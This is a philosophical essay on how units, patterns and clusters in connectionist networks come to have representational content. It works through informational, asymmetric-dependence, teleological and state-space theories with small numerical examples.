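In *How to Be a Meaning Holist* (1996), Lormand proposed that a representation has many meanings at once, so two people can share some of them even if the rest differ. Lormand divides the potential inferences involving a concept into groups, called units, which may overlap. Each unit is roughly a separate test for when to apply the concept, and each gives it a meaning. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) explains and criticises this proposal.

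In his example, a child called Larry has three tests for whether something is a bird: whether it is a feathered flying animal, whether his mother calls it "a bird", and whether it is similar enough to birds he has already met. His brother Moe, who is perhaps blind, has only the second test. Their total sets of meanings differ, but when both say that Tweetie is a bird, they agree at least that their mother calls Tweetie "a bird". Lormand also suggests adding referents to the list of meanings, which he argues would give a holist all the stability of a theory based on reference, as well as the finer meanings that psychology needs.

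This gives an attractive description of the Venus network. Before the link is added, A has one test, an evening sighting. Afterwards it has a second, since activity in B alone would give A 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Learning that there is one planet adds a meaning to A and keeps the old one, whereas on the total-role theory it replaces A's content.

Margolis and Laurence object that the units are no more stable than the concepts they are meant to stabilise, because they consist of concepts too. If Larry learns something new about feathers, his concept of a feather changes, and with it the test "feathered flying animal" and his concept of a bird. Because he believes that birds and humans are animals, his concepts of an animal and a human also change, and so does his concept of his mother. This changes the test "thing called 'a bird' by mommy" as well. If everything is connected, a single new belief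 changes all of a concept's meanings.

This seems decisive against the claim that many meanings can make an extreme holism stable. Lormand has a possible reply in a footnote, where he says some units might consist entirely of primitive representations, whose meanings don't depend on the others. Margolis and Laurence answer that all the resulting stability comes from the part of the theory that isn't holistic. They say the same about adding referents.

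For a perceptual network, a theory with such a part may be good enough. The first test for A stays the same after the new link is added, because an evening sighting is not another representation whose content could change. In the reading model, a fixed set of stroke nodes provides the tests for letters, and letters provide the tests for words. These tests stay the same if a modeller adds a word or changes the inhibition between words. But if feedback from words to letters counts as a test for K, K's content depends on the vocabulary again. To keep it stable, a theorist has to discount that feedback, even though it affects which letter the network settles on.

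Sharing a meaning is also not enough for having the same meaning. Suppose Larry wrongly believes that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of them, while Moe correctly believes both things about frogs. Margolis and Laurence point out that Larry's concept of a bird could then share more meanings with Moe's concept of a frog than with Moe's concept of a bird. Similarly, in the reading model, starting with WOR is a rough test for both WORK and WORD, so the nodes for those two words share that meaning if units may overlap.

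The part of Lormand's proposal that relies least on holism therefore carries over best. A node can have several tests, and can gain one without losing the others, as long as some tests ultimately rest on contents that don't come from connections between nodes. For A and B, these are the contents of whatever responds to light from the evening and morning sky.

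## Whether causes, information and function fix what a node represents

If a node's content doesn't come from other nodes, it presumably comes from some relation between the node and the world, and causation is the obvious candidate. The simple theory that a node represents whatever normally activates it relied heavily on the word "normally". *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) gives two reasons why causation alone isn't enough. First, a dog causes someone's representation of a dog, but so do the light that reaches her retina and the dog's ancestors, and she isn't representing those. Second, a cat can cause the same representation. If every cause is part of the content, the representation means "dog or cat", so she is correct when a cat causes it, and nobody ever mistakes a cat for a dog. Philosophers call the second difficulty the disjunction problem.

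To compare the main answers, suppose that a node for RUN receives 0.3 from each active letter node that matches RUN in its position, and becomes active when the sum reaches 0.55. The input RUN gives 0.9 and activates the node. RAN gives 0.6, because the R and the N match, so it activates the node too. CAT gives 0 and does not activate it. The candidates for the node's content are still the word, the letters in order, the shape and the pattern of light.

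### Information and a learning period

Fred Dretske tied content to information. The online guide *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes his 1981 condition as roughly that a state represents an object or property if and only if the probability of that object or property, given the state, is 1. If 95 of every 100 activations of the node occur at RUN and 5 at RAN, the probability of RUN given that the node is active is only 0.95, so the node does not meet the condition for representing RUN. It instead carries the information that RUN or RAN is present, and its activity at RAN is not an error.

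Dretske's remedy was a learning period. A teacher corrects the system until the node is active only at RUN, and the information the node carries during this period becomes its content. If the node later becomes active at RAN, it misrepresents. Suppose the lessons contain only RUN, CAT and DOG. The probability of RUN, given that the node is active, is 1 throughout the lessons, so the condition seems to give the right result.

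Fodor objected that we also have to consider what would have happened if the teacher had shown RAN. The node would have been active, so even during the lessons its activity depended on whether either word was present. Dretske can't easily ignore this, because he wants the probabilities to reflect lawful connections and not just what happened to come up in class. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a thesis on Fodor and Dretske, also concludes that appealing to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

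The learning period also does little to narrow down the four candidates. If all the lessons use one typeface and one lamp, each candidate has a probability of 1 when the node is active. Varying the lamp would rule out any single pattern of light, and adding lower-case letters would rule out any single shape. But no three-letter display could present the word without its letters in order, or the reverse.

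### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution needs no learning period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article of the same name, he first published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. For the RUN node, the main conditions are:

1. It is a law that RUN activates the node.
2. If RUN did not activate the node, RAN would not activate it either.
3. If RAN did not activate the node, RUN still would.

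RAN's power to activate the node then depends on RUN's, but not the other way round. So the node represents RUN, and it is an error when RAN activates it.

Condition 3 is easy to satisfy. If we raise the threshold from 0.55 to 0.7, RAN no longer activates the node and RUN still does. Condition 2 is harder. Raising the threshold to 0.95 stops both words from activating the node, as the condition requires. But we could also stop RUN from activating the node by lowering the middle U's weight from 0.3 to −0.1. RUN would then give 0.5, while RAN would still give 0.6 and activate the node. Each change alters one number by 0.4, and nothing about the network makes one of them the right change to consider.

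A defender could reply that the dependence holds between laws, whatever mechanism produces them. But this node's laws follow from its weights and threshold, and it is hard to see what else could determine whether one law depends on the other. The theory is more plausible for people's concepts, because someone who had never applied "dog" to dogs would be unlikely to apply it to cats in poor light.

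Another problem is that RUN activates the node only through a pattern of light, so the word's power to activate the node seems to depend on the light's. The node would then represent the light rather than the word. Fodor answers that a word can reach people through indefinitely many patterns, so no single pattern is necessary, and he doubts that the open-ended collection of patterns figures in any law. This answer isn't available for the reading model, which has one typeface and a fixed set of strokes for each word.

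### Functions, and what the frog sees

Teleological theories start from biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on the usual account, a thing's function is roughly what things of its type were selected for. A thing can therefore have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. Function thus gives theorists a standard for judging a representation wrong, which causes and probabilities alone do not. Selection can also happen within a lifetime, through learning or conditioning. This matters for the RUN node, because reading is much too recent for evolution to have produced a detector for an English word.

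Ruth Millikan's version concentrates on whatever uses a representation. In an example from *Teleosemantics* (2016), one monkey gives a call and others respond, and the content of the call depends on when their response would help them survive. Roughly, then, a node represents whatever directly and specifically explains how the use of its activity led to past success. Karen Neander concentrates on how a representation arises. On her version, a node represents what it has the function of responding to, within the limits of what the system can discriminate.

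Suppose the RUN node makes a child say "run" aloud, and the child still responds this way because a teacher praised correct answers. The praise depended on which word was on the page, so Millikan's theory suggests that the node represents the word RUN and that a child who says "run" on seeing RAN has made an error. Neander's theory suggests that the node represents something broader, such as that at least two of the letters R, U and N are in their places, because that is all the node can detect, in which case responding to RAN with "run" would not be an error.

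Philosophers have argued about the same choice for decades using the example of a frog. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) discusses a simplified version in which a cell in the frog's retina becomes active when a fly passes, and this activity makes the tongue dart to the fly's location. The frog will also snap at a small dark pellet moving on the end of a wire. The cell could represent a fly, something nutritious that flies, or a little black thing.

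Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine whether a frog represents flies or little black things if all the little black things in its past were flies. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because they swallowed something nutritious, not because it was small and black, even if the same objects were all three. This counts against "little black thing" and also against "something that promotes fitness", which restates that catching the thing helped the frog without explaining how. But a frog benefits equally from catching a fly and from catching a flying nutritious object, and these two descriptions seem to explain its survival equally well. Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them.

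Neander prefers a content that includes the pellet, partly because the frog's detector has not malfunctioned when it responds to one. Shea denies that misrepresentation requires a malfunction, since a detector that works properly can still fail in unusual surroundings. He adds that a content that includes pellets can't explain why a toad does badly in a place full of small dark objects that aren't food. This seems a good reason to prefer his answer for explaining success and failure, though Neander's may be more useful to someone who wants to know what triggers the detector. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts, including Shea's, and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

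### Shea's explanatory correlations

Shea combines function with correlation. He needs three definitions:

- A component carries *exploitable correlational information* about a condition if its being in a certain state raises the probability of the condition throughout some region, or lowers it throughout the region, for a single underlying reason.
- An output is a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly and, in addition, either it has been stabilised or someone designed the system to produce it. Robust production means, roughly, producing the output from a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. Evolution, learning and contribution to an organism's survival can each stabilise an output.
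- *Unmediated explanatory information*, or UE information, is the exploitable correlational information carried by components that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, through those components' implementing an algorithm.

If a component carries UE information about a condition, it represents that condition. Shea intends this to be sufficient for content but not necessary, because he thinks some representations get their content from a correspondence between their structure and the world's.

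The word "unmediated" excludes any correlation that helps to explain behaviour only when the explanation also mentions a further correlation. The frog's cell correlates with little black things, but this helps to explain how frogs feed only if we add that little black things tend to be food. The correlation with flies needs no such addition.

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line on a workbench to a power source. To add numbers to his example, suppose the source is at 10 and the machine is at 4. One register correlates with the machine's position and another with the source's location. The machine subtracts the first register's value from the second's and moves forward until the difference is 0. If a fault makes the position register read 2 too high, the machine stops at 8 and fails to recharge. The register has misrepresented the machine's position, which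 explains the failure. If the workbench is darker at one end, the register also correlates with brightness, but that correlation explains the machine's success only because brightness correlates with position.

For the RUN node, the result depends on the task. If a robot has learned from rewards to run when it sees RUN, in many typefaces and under different lighting, the node's correlation with the word directly explains the robot's success. Shape and light matter only because they correlate with the word. If the robot were rewarded for naming the letters instead, the node's correlation with the letters would directly explain its success. In both cases, the node's activity in response to RAN is an error, since the robot runs when it shouldn't or names a U that isn't there.

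The correlation need not be perfect, so a probability of 0.95 is acceptable. It also need not be the strongest one available. For example, the frog's cell may well correlate more closely with the light on its retina than with flies. Shea also has a reason not to assign the RUN node a vaguer content, such as that some three-letter word is present. If the RUN and CAT nodes have different effects on what the system does, assigning them different contents usually explains more.

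He applies this approach to nodes. On his view, an output node in a simple feedforward network can have a complete correctness condition, such as that the object is in a certain category, even though no part of the node has a content of its own. This is close to Lormand's idea of a simple proposition, and it includes an account of when such a proposition is true.

### How finely these theories can distinguish contents

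Having a heart and having kidneys are easy to distinguish, even if every actual creature with one has the other. A machine that saves patients by restarting their hearts succeeds because they have hearts, not because they have kidneys. As Shea stresses, we can't in general substitute one property for another in a causal explanation just because the same things have both.

"Triangular" and "trilateral" are harder to separate. Among straight-sided figures, three angles and three sides always have the same probability given a node's activity, so Dretske's condition can't distinguish them. Fodor's can't either, since no possible change would let one property activate the node without the other. Past success doesn't distinguish them, because every triangular thing that contributed to it was also trilateral.

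One reply appeals to structure, which a single node lacks. But one node could take its inputs from corner detectors and another from side detectors, which would give them different roles. Their contents would then depend partly on other nodes again, although in this case those nodes could get their own contents from causes or functions.

Shea's requirement of an unmediated role may help a little more. Suppose one machine puts a rubber cap on each corner of a sign, and another glues a strip along each side. Both need three pieces for a triangular sign. The number of corners explains the first machine's success directly, while the number of sides explains it only through the geometrical fact that the two numbers are equal. If that fact counts as a further correlation, a node in the first machine represents corners. This answer is promising for tasks that deal with corners or sides separately,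 but it doesn't help with a node whose only function is to make a system say "triangle".

Another reply is to accept the indeterminacy. Shea argues that we should expect it in simple systems, which can't make distinctions as fine as those in English. Such a system has either several closely related contents or one content that English words are too precise to express. That is reasonable for a frog, and probably for early reading. Egan sees the same limit as a failure of the theories. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that neither informational nor teleological accounts are enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content that philosophers usually assume mental representations have.

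None of these theories alone distinguishes two thoughts of Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories generally concern what a representation refers to, not its mode of presentation, and Shea explicitly sets Fregean sense aside. Any difference in content between the two nodes for Venus would have to come from their roles.

### What training adds

Dretske's later account already gave learning a larger role. In a case that Shea discusses, an internal state correlates with whether a peanut is on the left or the right, and because of this correlation it comes to control which way an animal reaches. Shea drops the requirement that the correlation exist before learning. He says it can develop while feedback is shaping the behaviour, as it does when people train artificial neural networks. This matters for hidden nodes, which usually start with random weights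 and correlate with nothing useful.

An error signal also improves on the simple learning period. Suppose that RAN appears in training and wrongly activates the RUN node. The desired activation is 0 but the actual activation is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the delta rule lowers the weight from each active letter node by 0.1. The weights from the R and the N fall to 0.2, and the weight from the middle A falls from 0 to −0.1. RAN now gives the RUN node an input of 0.3 and RUN gives it 0.7, so only RUN activates the node.

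Suppose a smudge makes the A look like a U, leaving the U node at 0.8 and the A node at 0.2. This RAN gives 0.62 and activates the node. Fodor could point out that the same smudged display would have activated the node during training, but it would also have produced a correction. Training therefore supplies a standard that does not depend on how the node responds.

Whether such a history gives anything a function depends on what a function requires. Larry Wright originally proposed that a thing's function is a result of it that explains why it is there. This counts too many results as functions. If a man grips a live pole and the current prevents him from letting go, conducting the current explains why his grip is still there, but it isn't the function of his grip. Wright later required the result to be beneficial in some way. A critic could therefore say that an error signal creates no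 function, because nothing is good or bad for a network. Shea doesn't require a benefit of this kind. On his account, an output has a function if the system produces it robustly and learning has systematically stabilised it. If we accept that, a trained network's outputs have functions, and a node gets its content by helping to explain how the network produces them.

Shea's example of a child who learns to clap suggests that the content does not come from the person who labelled the training examples. The parent smiles because of what the parent thinks, but the clapping gets its function from the effect of the smiles on the child. A label can shape a network in the same way. If someone consistently labels italic RAN as RUN, the function that comes from learning will include the mistake, while the function that comes from design may not. Shea allows for such conflicts. For example, a rat that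 learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a task function that does not help it survive.

The training signal alone does not determine whether a node represents a word or three letters, because the desired activation at RUN is 1 whichever the trainer has in mind. Learning without feedback leaves content even less determinate. Shea says that when classical conditioning has produced a new association that does not yet guide behaviour, the association's function is highly indeterminate. The same is presumably true of a node that Hebb's rule has connected to others but that doesn't yet affect any output.

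McClelland and Rumelhart wired the 1981 reading model by hand and did not train it. Since they designed it, Shea would allow it to have task functions, but he does not count design as a source of underived content, because the content would then depend on what the designers had in mind. Also, if the model's function is to imitate readers, a misreading can even be a success. But when a child learns to read, feedback from teachers and from whether a sentence makes sense can give the child's corresponding states a function of their own. The hand-wired model is therefore a poor test of whether nodes in a reader's mind have underived content.

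Because Shea's theory ties content to history, if a random process produced a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one, its nodes would have no content until learning or survival gave its outputs a function. He accepts this for simple systems because he thinks there is not yet any success or failure for content to explain.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks computational explanations don't need contents of this kind. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she discusses David Marr's theory of early vision, which includes a filter that calculates how quickly light intensity changes across the retinal image. The theory identifies the filter by the mathematical function it computes, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The filter would compute the same function in surroundings where light behaved very differently and its output no longer corresponded to edges. Similarly, a mechanism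 that guides the hand subtracts one vector from another, and a sailor can do the same subtraction to work out a course to buried treasure.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Heemskerk reconstructs Egan's argument that descriptions such as "represents a face" are a gloss, which scientists choose to connect a theory with what they wanted to explain. Egan holds that content belongs to the theory proper only if the theory identifies states partly by their content and a privileged natural relation determines that content, and she argues that neither condition holds. The theory itself includes the mathematical function, the algorithm, and facts about what the internal states vary with in normal surroundings. On this view, calling a node "the RUN node" is a convenient way to explain what it contributes to reading.

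Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of macaques meets them. Chang and Tsao described faces by 25 measures of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture and hue. They found that some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, a dot product, which multiplies each of the 50 measures of a face by the cell's sensitivity to it and adds the results. Heemskerk argues that, because the function is the same, the study distinguishes the two kinds of cell by what they represent.

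Egan could answer that dot products with different lists of sensitivities are different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle fixes the numbers in each list. They come from how the cell responds to particular features of faces, and without referring to those features we would not understand what the cell contributes to recognising a face. This shows that the explanation needs facts about the world outside the animal, but Egan already includes such facts in the theory proper, so it remains open whether they amount to content.

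Heemskerk also argues that a cell represents only what the rest of the brain can decode from its activity, which may be much less than an experimenter can decode with a computer. This limit depends on the brain, not on which description a scientist finds convenient. If a change in the world altered a content within the limit, the animal would either fail at the task or have to perform it differently. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells, and they suggest that the brain uses a similar method. Heemskerk acknowledges that this suggestion needs further tests.

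Heemskerk's answer to the charge that content is only a gloss is reasonable, if the tests bear it out. Shea answers that content depends on which correlations causally explain a system's performance, and that they explain it whether or not anyone describes them as content. But the two answers can favour different contents. Heemskerk suggests that a toad may be able to decode only little black dots, even if flies are what improve its chances of feeding, whereas Shea holds that the frog's cell represents flies. Heemskerk also doesn't require very fine content, only content determinate enough for the explanation. In the face study, "shape" means the positions of landmarks that the researchers marked on photographs.

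## Content in distributed representations

Chang and Tsao reconstructed each face from the combined activity of many cells. If the monkey's brain represents a particular face, the vehicle is therefore probably a pattern over many cells rather than a single cell. Unlike the nodes of an ultralocal network, patterns can overlap, and one can be part of another. A pattern's content might then have parts too, and so be finer than a single node's content could be.

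### A cup with coffee, minus the cup

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, discusses an example that Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate in 1984. Take the pattern that represents a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. What remains should represent coffee. Smolensky imagines a network whose nodes each stand for a fairly simple feature, or microfeature:

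| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Smolensky says that the remainder does represent coffee, but only coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would leave something more like burnt-smelling granules in a cylindrical stack, and starting from a coffee tree would leave brown beans hanging in the air. So the network represents coffee with a family of similar patterns rather than a single one, and Smolensky thinks that later processing treats these patterns alike because of what they have in common. The word "coffee", by contrast, is the same in "cup with coffee" and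 "can with coffee".

Lormand replies that the content seems to depend on context only because Smolensky has assigned the wrong contents. If one active node means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt odour", the two together should mean "hot liquid with a burnt odour". The remainder then represents, wherever it occurs, a hot brown liquid that has a burnt odour, a certain shape and porcelain around it. Lormand tests the two readings by asking what the patterns respond to. A pattern for a cup with coffee should, at least ideally, respond to a cup of coffee beans. Smolensky's pattern doesn't, and it might respond to a hot brown liquid that only looked and smelled like coffee.

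The two readings differ even at a coarse grain, because coffee beans are coffee but not a hot liquid, and imitation coffee could be a hot brown liquid without being coffee. We therefore don't need modes of presentation to distinguish the two contents. The example mainly shows that a short English label can be badly wrong. On Lormand's reading, the content of the pattern is only as fine-grained and determinate as the contents of its nodes. If no fact settles whether a node represents a burnt odour or the chemical that causes it, the conjunction of those contents is indeterminate in the same way.

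Lormand also doubts that a family of patterns could represent coffee. The network would have to treat the liquid in the cup, the granules in the can and the beans on the tree as the same stuff, and Smolensky doesn't explain how resemblance among the patterns achieves this. A further symbol could group the patterns, but it might then mean coffee in every context. Lormand also considers whether the network could follow a chain of overlapping patterns from the liquid to the granules to the beans. It would then have to avoid chains that lead to tea or cocoa beans.

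Lormand's own reading of the content is roughly "x is a hot liquid and x has a burnt odour", but nothing in the pattern represents that one thing has both features. A cup of hot water next to burnt toast would activate the same two nodes. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes a similar problem for networks with one node per concept. Such a network would represent "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" in the same way, by activating the nodes for the girl, John and loving.

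### Patterns without literal parts

Smolensky later developed a method that solves this problem by binding each item to a role. It represents both as vectors, which are lists of activations, and binds them by multiplying every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is called a tensor product, and each of its numbers is the activation of one node. The network then adds the bindings together.

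For example, let the vector for John be (1, 1) and the vector for Mary be (1, −1). Let the lover role also be (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1). Each binding gives four products, so four nodes are enough. To keep the example small, the relation of loving is fixed and has no vector.

| Pattern | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as the one who loves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
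| Mary as the one who is loved | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum: John loves Mary** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mary as the one who loves | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| John as the one who is loved | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Sum: Mary loves John** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and a simple process can recover who loves whom. In the pattern for "John loves Mary", adding node 2 to node 1 and node 4 to node 3 gives (2, 2), John's vector at double strength. Subtracting instead gives (2, −2), Mary's vector at double strength.

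Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that patterns like these could explain systematicity without a language of thought. General and reliable processes build the patterns from constituents and can recover the constituents, but the patterns do not literally contain them. For example, the pattern for John as the one who loves has all four nodes at 1, but the pattern for "John loves Mary" has nodes 2 and 3 at 0. Van Gelder calls such patterns nonconcatenative, whereas a written sentence is concatenative because it contains its words.

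Lormand agrees that these patterns have no syntactic parts, but he thinks a network must convert them into representations that have such parts before it can reason with them. He imagines little people in the head who write mental sentences on blackboards. When the boards fill up, the people replace each sentence with an abbreviation that has no meaningful parts. To use a rule such as "if I want some X and there is some in container Y, find container Y", they have to expand the abbreviations, since the rule applies to the parts. They could link one abbreviation directly to another, but then they would need a separate link for every case. Lormand concludes that such a network either has a language of thought or is merely associationist.

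This seems too strong. In the example above, reversing the sign of nodes 2 and 4 turns the pattern for "John loves Mary" into the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same operation exchanges the roles of any two people the network can represent, without recovering either person's vector. If the relation were "is married to" instead of "loves", this would be a valid inference by a general rule. Chalmers also reports experimental evidence that networks can perform such operations directly on distributed representations. Lormand objects that a network still has a language of thought if it expands its patterns whenever a situation is not routine. That may be true of many networks, but it doesn't show that general rules always require expansion.

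The choice of role vectors can also affect whether the parts are literally present, even when it makes little difference to what the network does. If the two role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), John's vector would occupy nodes 1 and 3 and Mary's nodes 2 and 4, much as two words occupy different places in a sentence. The patterns would then have literal parts, but they would represent the same propositions, and a general operation could still exchange the roles.

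Aydede regards this as only a difference in implementation. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is, and they doubted that a process could respond to absent constituents. Aydede answers by describing propositional logic without choosing a notation. The logic needs an operation that takes any two sentences to their conjunction. Different inputs must give different results, and the inputs must be computable from the result. A notation can meet these conditions even if its conjunctions don't contain their conjuncts. So a network with such patterns can have a language of thought by his definition, if its processes respond to the structure. He leaves open whether any existing network's processes do.

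The pattern alone does not determine its constituents. The activations (2, 0, 0, 2) also result from binding an item (2, 0) to a role (1, 0) and another item (0, 2) to a role (0, 1), and these items could stand for other people. The right analysis has to be settled by how the network builds its patterns and what later processes extract from them. If these facts do settle it, the network can distinguish two thoughts that have the same constituents in different roles, which a set of active microfeatures cannot do.

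Tensor products help less with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. Separate item vectors for the names would give "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" different patterns. This distinguishes only the vehicles, as two nodes or two mental symbols would, and leaves open whether the contents differ.

### Position in activation space

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics treats each possible activation pattern in a layer of nodes as a point in a space with one axis per node. For a layer of three nodes, the space is three-dimensional, and a point's coordinates are the three activations. Churchland at first took each axis to stand for a microfeature, so a point's coordinates gave its content.

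Fodor and Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of nodes could then never have the same contents, because each additional node adds an axis, and therefore a feature. If one network represents something as wet and potable and another represents it as wet, potable and H2O, the contents differ, however similar the networks are in other ways.

In 1998 Churchland proposed instead that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. His evidence was an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, published in 2000 and described in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples from the Munsell Book of Color into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four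 ways, for networks with 96, 12, 5 and 1 input nodes, and varied the number of hidden nodes from 1 to 10. Every network had five output nodes, one for each colour.

Once a network classified most samples correctly, they stopped training it, presented all the samples again and recorded the activations of the hidden nodes. They calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of samples (196,251 pairs for 627 samples) and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart. They could then compare the rankings from two networks, even if the networks differed in size, using a score that ranges from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

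A small example shows how the comparison works. Suppose one network has two hidden nodes, another has three, and each receives the same three samples:

| Sample or pair | Network with two hidden nodes | Network with three hidden nodes |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| purple | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.7, 0.5) |
| green | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) |
| distance from red to purple | 0.22 | 0.28 |
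| distance from purple to green | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| distance from red to green | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The activations have nothing obvious in common, but the pairs come in the same order, so the score is +1.

Laakso and Cottrell found high similarity scores for every pair of trained networks except those with fewer than three hidden nodes. Scores were not high when they compared the input layers, so the similarity did not come simply from how the samples were encoded. This is good evidence that networks with different weights and sizes can arrive at the same arrangement, but weaker evidence about content, partly because the test requires the same samples in both networks. Those samples link the two spaces through the world, as shared reference does when we compare inferential roles.

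Fodor and Lepore accepted neither the experiment nor the new proposal as an account of content. They repeated their objections that extra dimensions change the content and that similarity of content presupposes sameness. Shea grants the second point but thinks it doesn't undermine Churchland's account, because two networks that start with the same weights and learn from the same samples in the same order would have a similarity score of exactly +1. Sameness of content is therefore possible, even if it almost never occurs, and similarity is enough in practice.

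Another objection is harder to answer for anyone who identifies content with position. Francisco Calvo Garzón pointed out in 2003 that networks can learn to classify the same properties from different samples, and will then probably arrange those properties differently. A dog breeder and someone who has never owned a dog may group dogs differently, although both can think about dogs. If the whole arrangement determines the content of each point, the two people share no thoughts about dogs, which is the problem of holism.

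In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compare large vision models and language models by checking whether the same items are nearest neighbours in each. They report that more capable models match more closely, and suggest that such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. But this measure also captures only which items are close to each other. Two models could both group pictures of Venus with descriptions of it, but differ in whether they represent the planet in one way or two.

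### Clusters as vehicles

Shea's own proposal gives arrangement a smaller role. In a trained network, the points that correspond to correctly classified samples often fall into clusters. Shea proposes that these clusters, rather than single nodes, are the basic vehicles of content in the hidden layers. Nearby points produce similar input to the next layer whatever the weights are, so the network processes all the points in a cluster in much the same way. The proposal also offers an answer to Fodor and Lepore's objection about dimensions, because a network with four hidden nodes and one with nine can sort the same samples into the same clusters.

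Shea argues that clusters have content because they help to explain how a network classifies samples that it never met in training. The explanation applies under four conditions:

1. The network classifies some new samples correctly.
2. The new samples fall into the same hidden clusters as samples from the training set.
3. They do so because they share a property with those samples.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

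An active cluster represents the present sample as having a certain property. This property must be common to the samples in the cluster and distinctive of them, and it must be causally or constitutively relevant to the properties that the outputs represent. If a new sample falls into the cluster without having the property, the cluster misrepresents that sample.

A network can represent a property that the modeller did not have in mind. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about family relationships, and its hidden layer became sensitive to people's ages and nationalities, which were not given in the training data. Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a text, using only arbitrary codes for words. Its hidden patterns separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. In a well-known failure, a network seemed to detect tanks in photographs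 but had learned to distinguish morning photographs from afternoon ones. It failed on new photographs, so there is no reason under Shea's conditions to say that it represented tanks.

On Shea's account, hidden clusters get their content from the outputs, and the outputs of these networks get theirs from the people who set the training task. His later theory of task functions is meant to remove this dependence on people.

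The rule also relies on an assumption about which properties are eligible. If all the samples in a cluster are red, they are also all "red or blue or green or yellow". Shea excludes this content by considering only properties that could figure in natural laws, and he leaves it to other philosophers to determine which ones those are. This approach is reasonable for strange disjunctions, but it doesn't separate "triangular" from "trilateral".

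Frege cases fit the rule even less well. Suppose evening and morning sightings of Venus produce two clusters in one hidden layer. Shea requires different clusters in a layer to have distinctive contents, so these can't both mean just that Venus is present. They would have to represent something like Venus in the evening and Venus in the morning. Because those contents differ in what they are about, the network would not have two ways of representing the same thing. Here too, Shea's theory deals with reference and not with Fregean sense.

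Shea rejects the idea that senses can be found in the arrangement of the clusters, which can differ between two networks even when the clusters have the same reference. A person who thinks that Hesperus rises in the evening uses both her concept of Hesperus and her concept of evening. But a network that activates one cluster does not also activate the neighbouring ones, and the distance between clusters does not represent any fact about what they stand for. This is a good reason not to treat distance as a belief that links two concepts, though distances could still help explain which samples a network confuses.

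Clusters can also combine to a limited extent. Suppose a cluster around (0.8, 0.1) represents that the sample is red and one around (0.1, 0.8) that it is round. A third cluster around their sum, (0.9, 0.9), can then represent that the sample is red and round. This combination superimposes its constituents, as in Smolensky's tensor products. Such a combination may not be available, however. If activations can't exceed 1, for instance, the sum of clusters at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2) is (1.5, 0.5), which is outside the space.

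### Beliefs without separate places

Patterns and clusters are active only while a network is processing something. People also have beliefs they are not currently using, and a network has to store anything similar in its weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, there are no such things as beliefs, but they do not argue that the models are right.

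Their argument begins with the ordinary assumptions that a belief has a content, can cause behaviour and other beliefs, and is functionally discrete, meaning that someone can gain, lose or use it separately from others. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He then hears the butler say that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the morning train. Either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about which one did, even if Clouseau has long had both.

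Older models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network in the style of Collins and Quillian, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition and leave the rest unchanged, and can check which propositions were active during a search.

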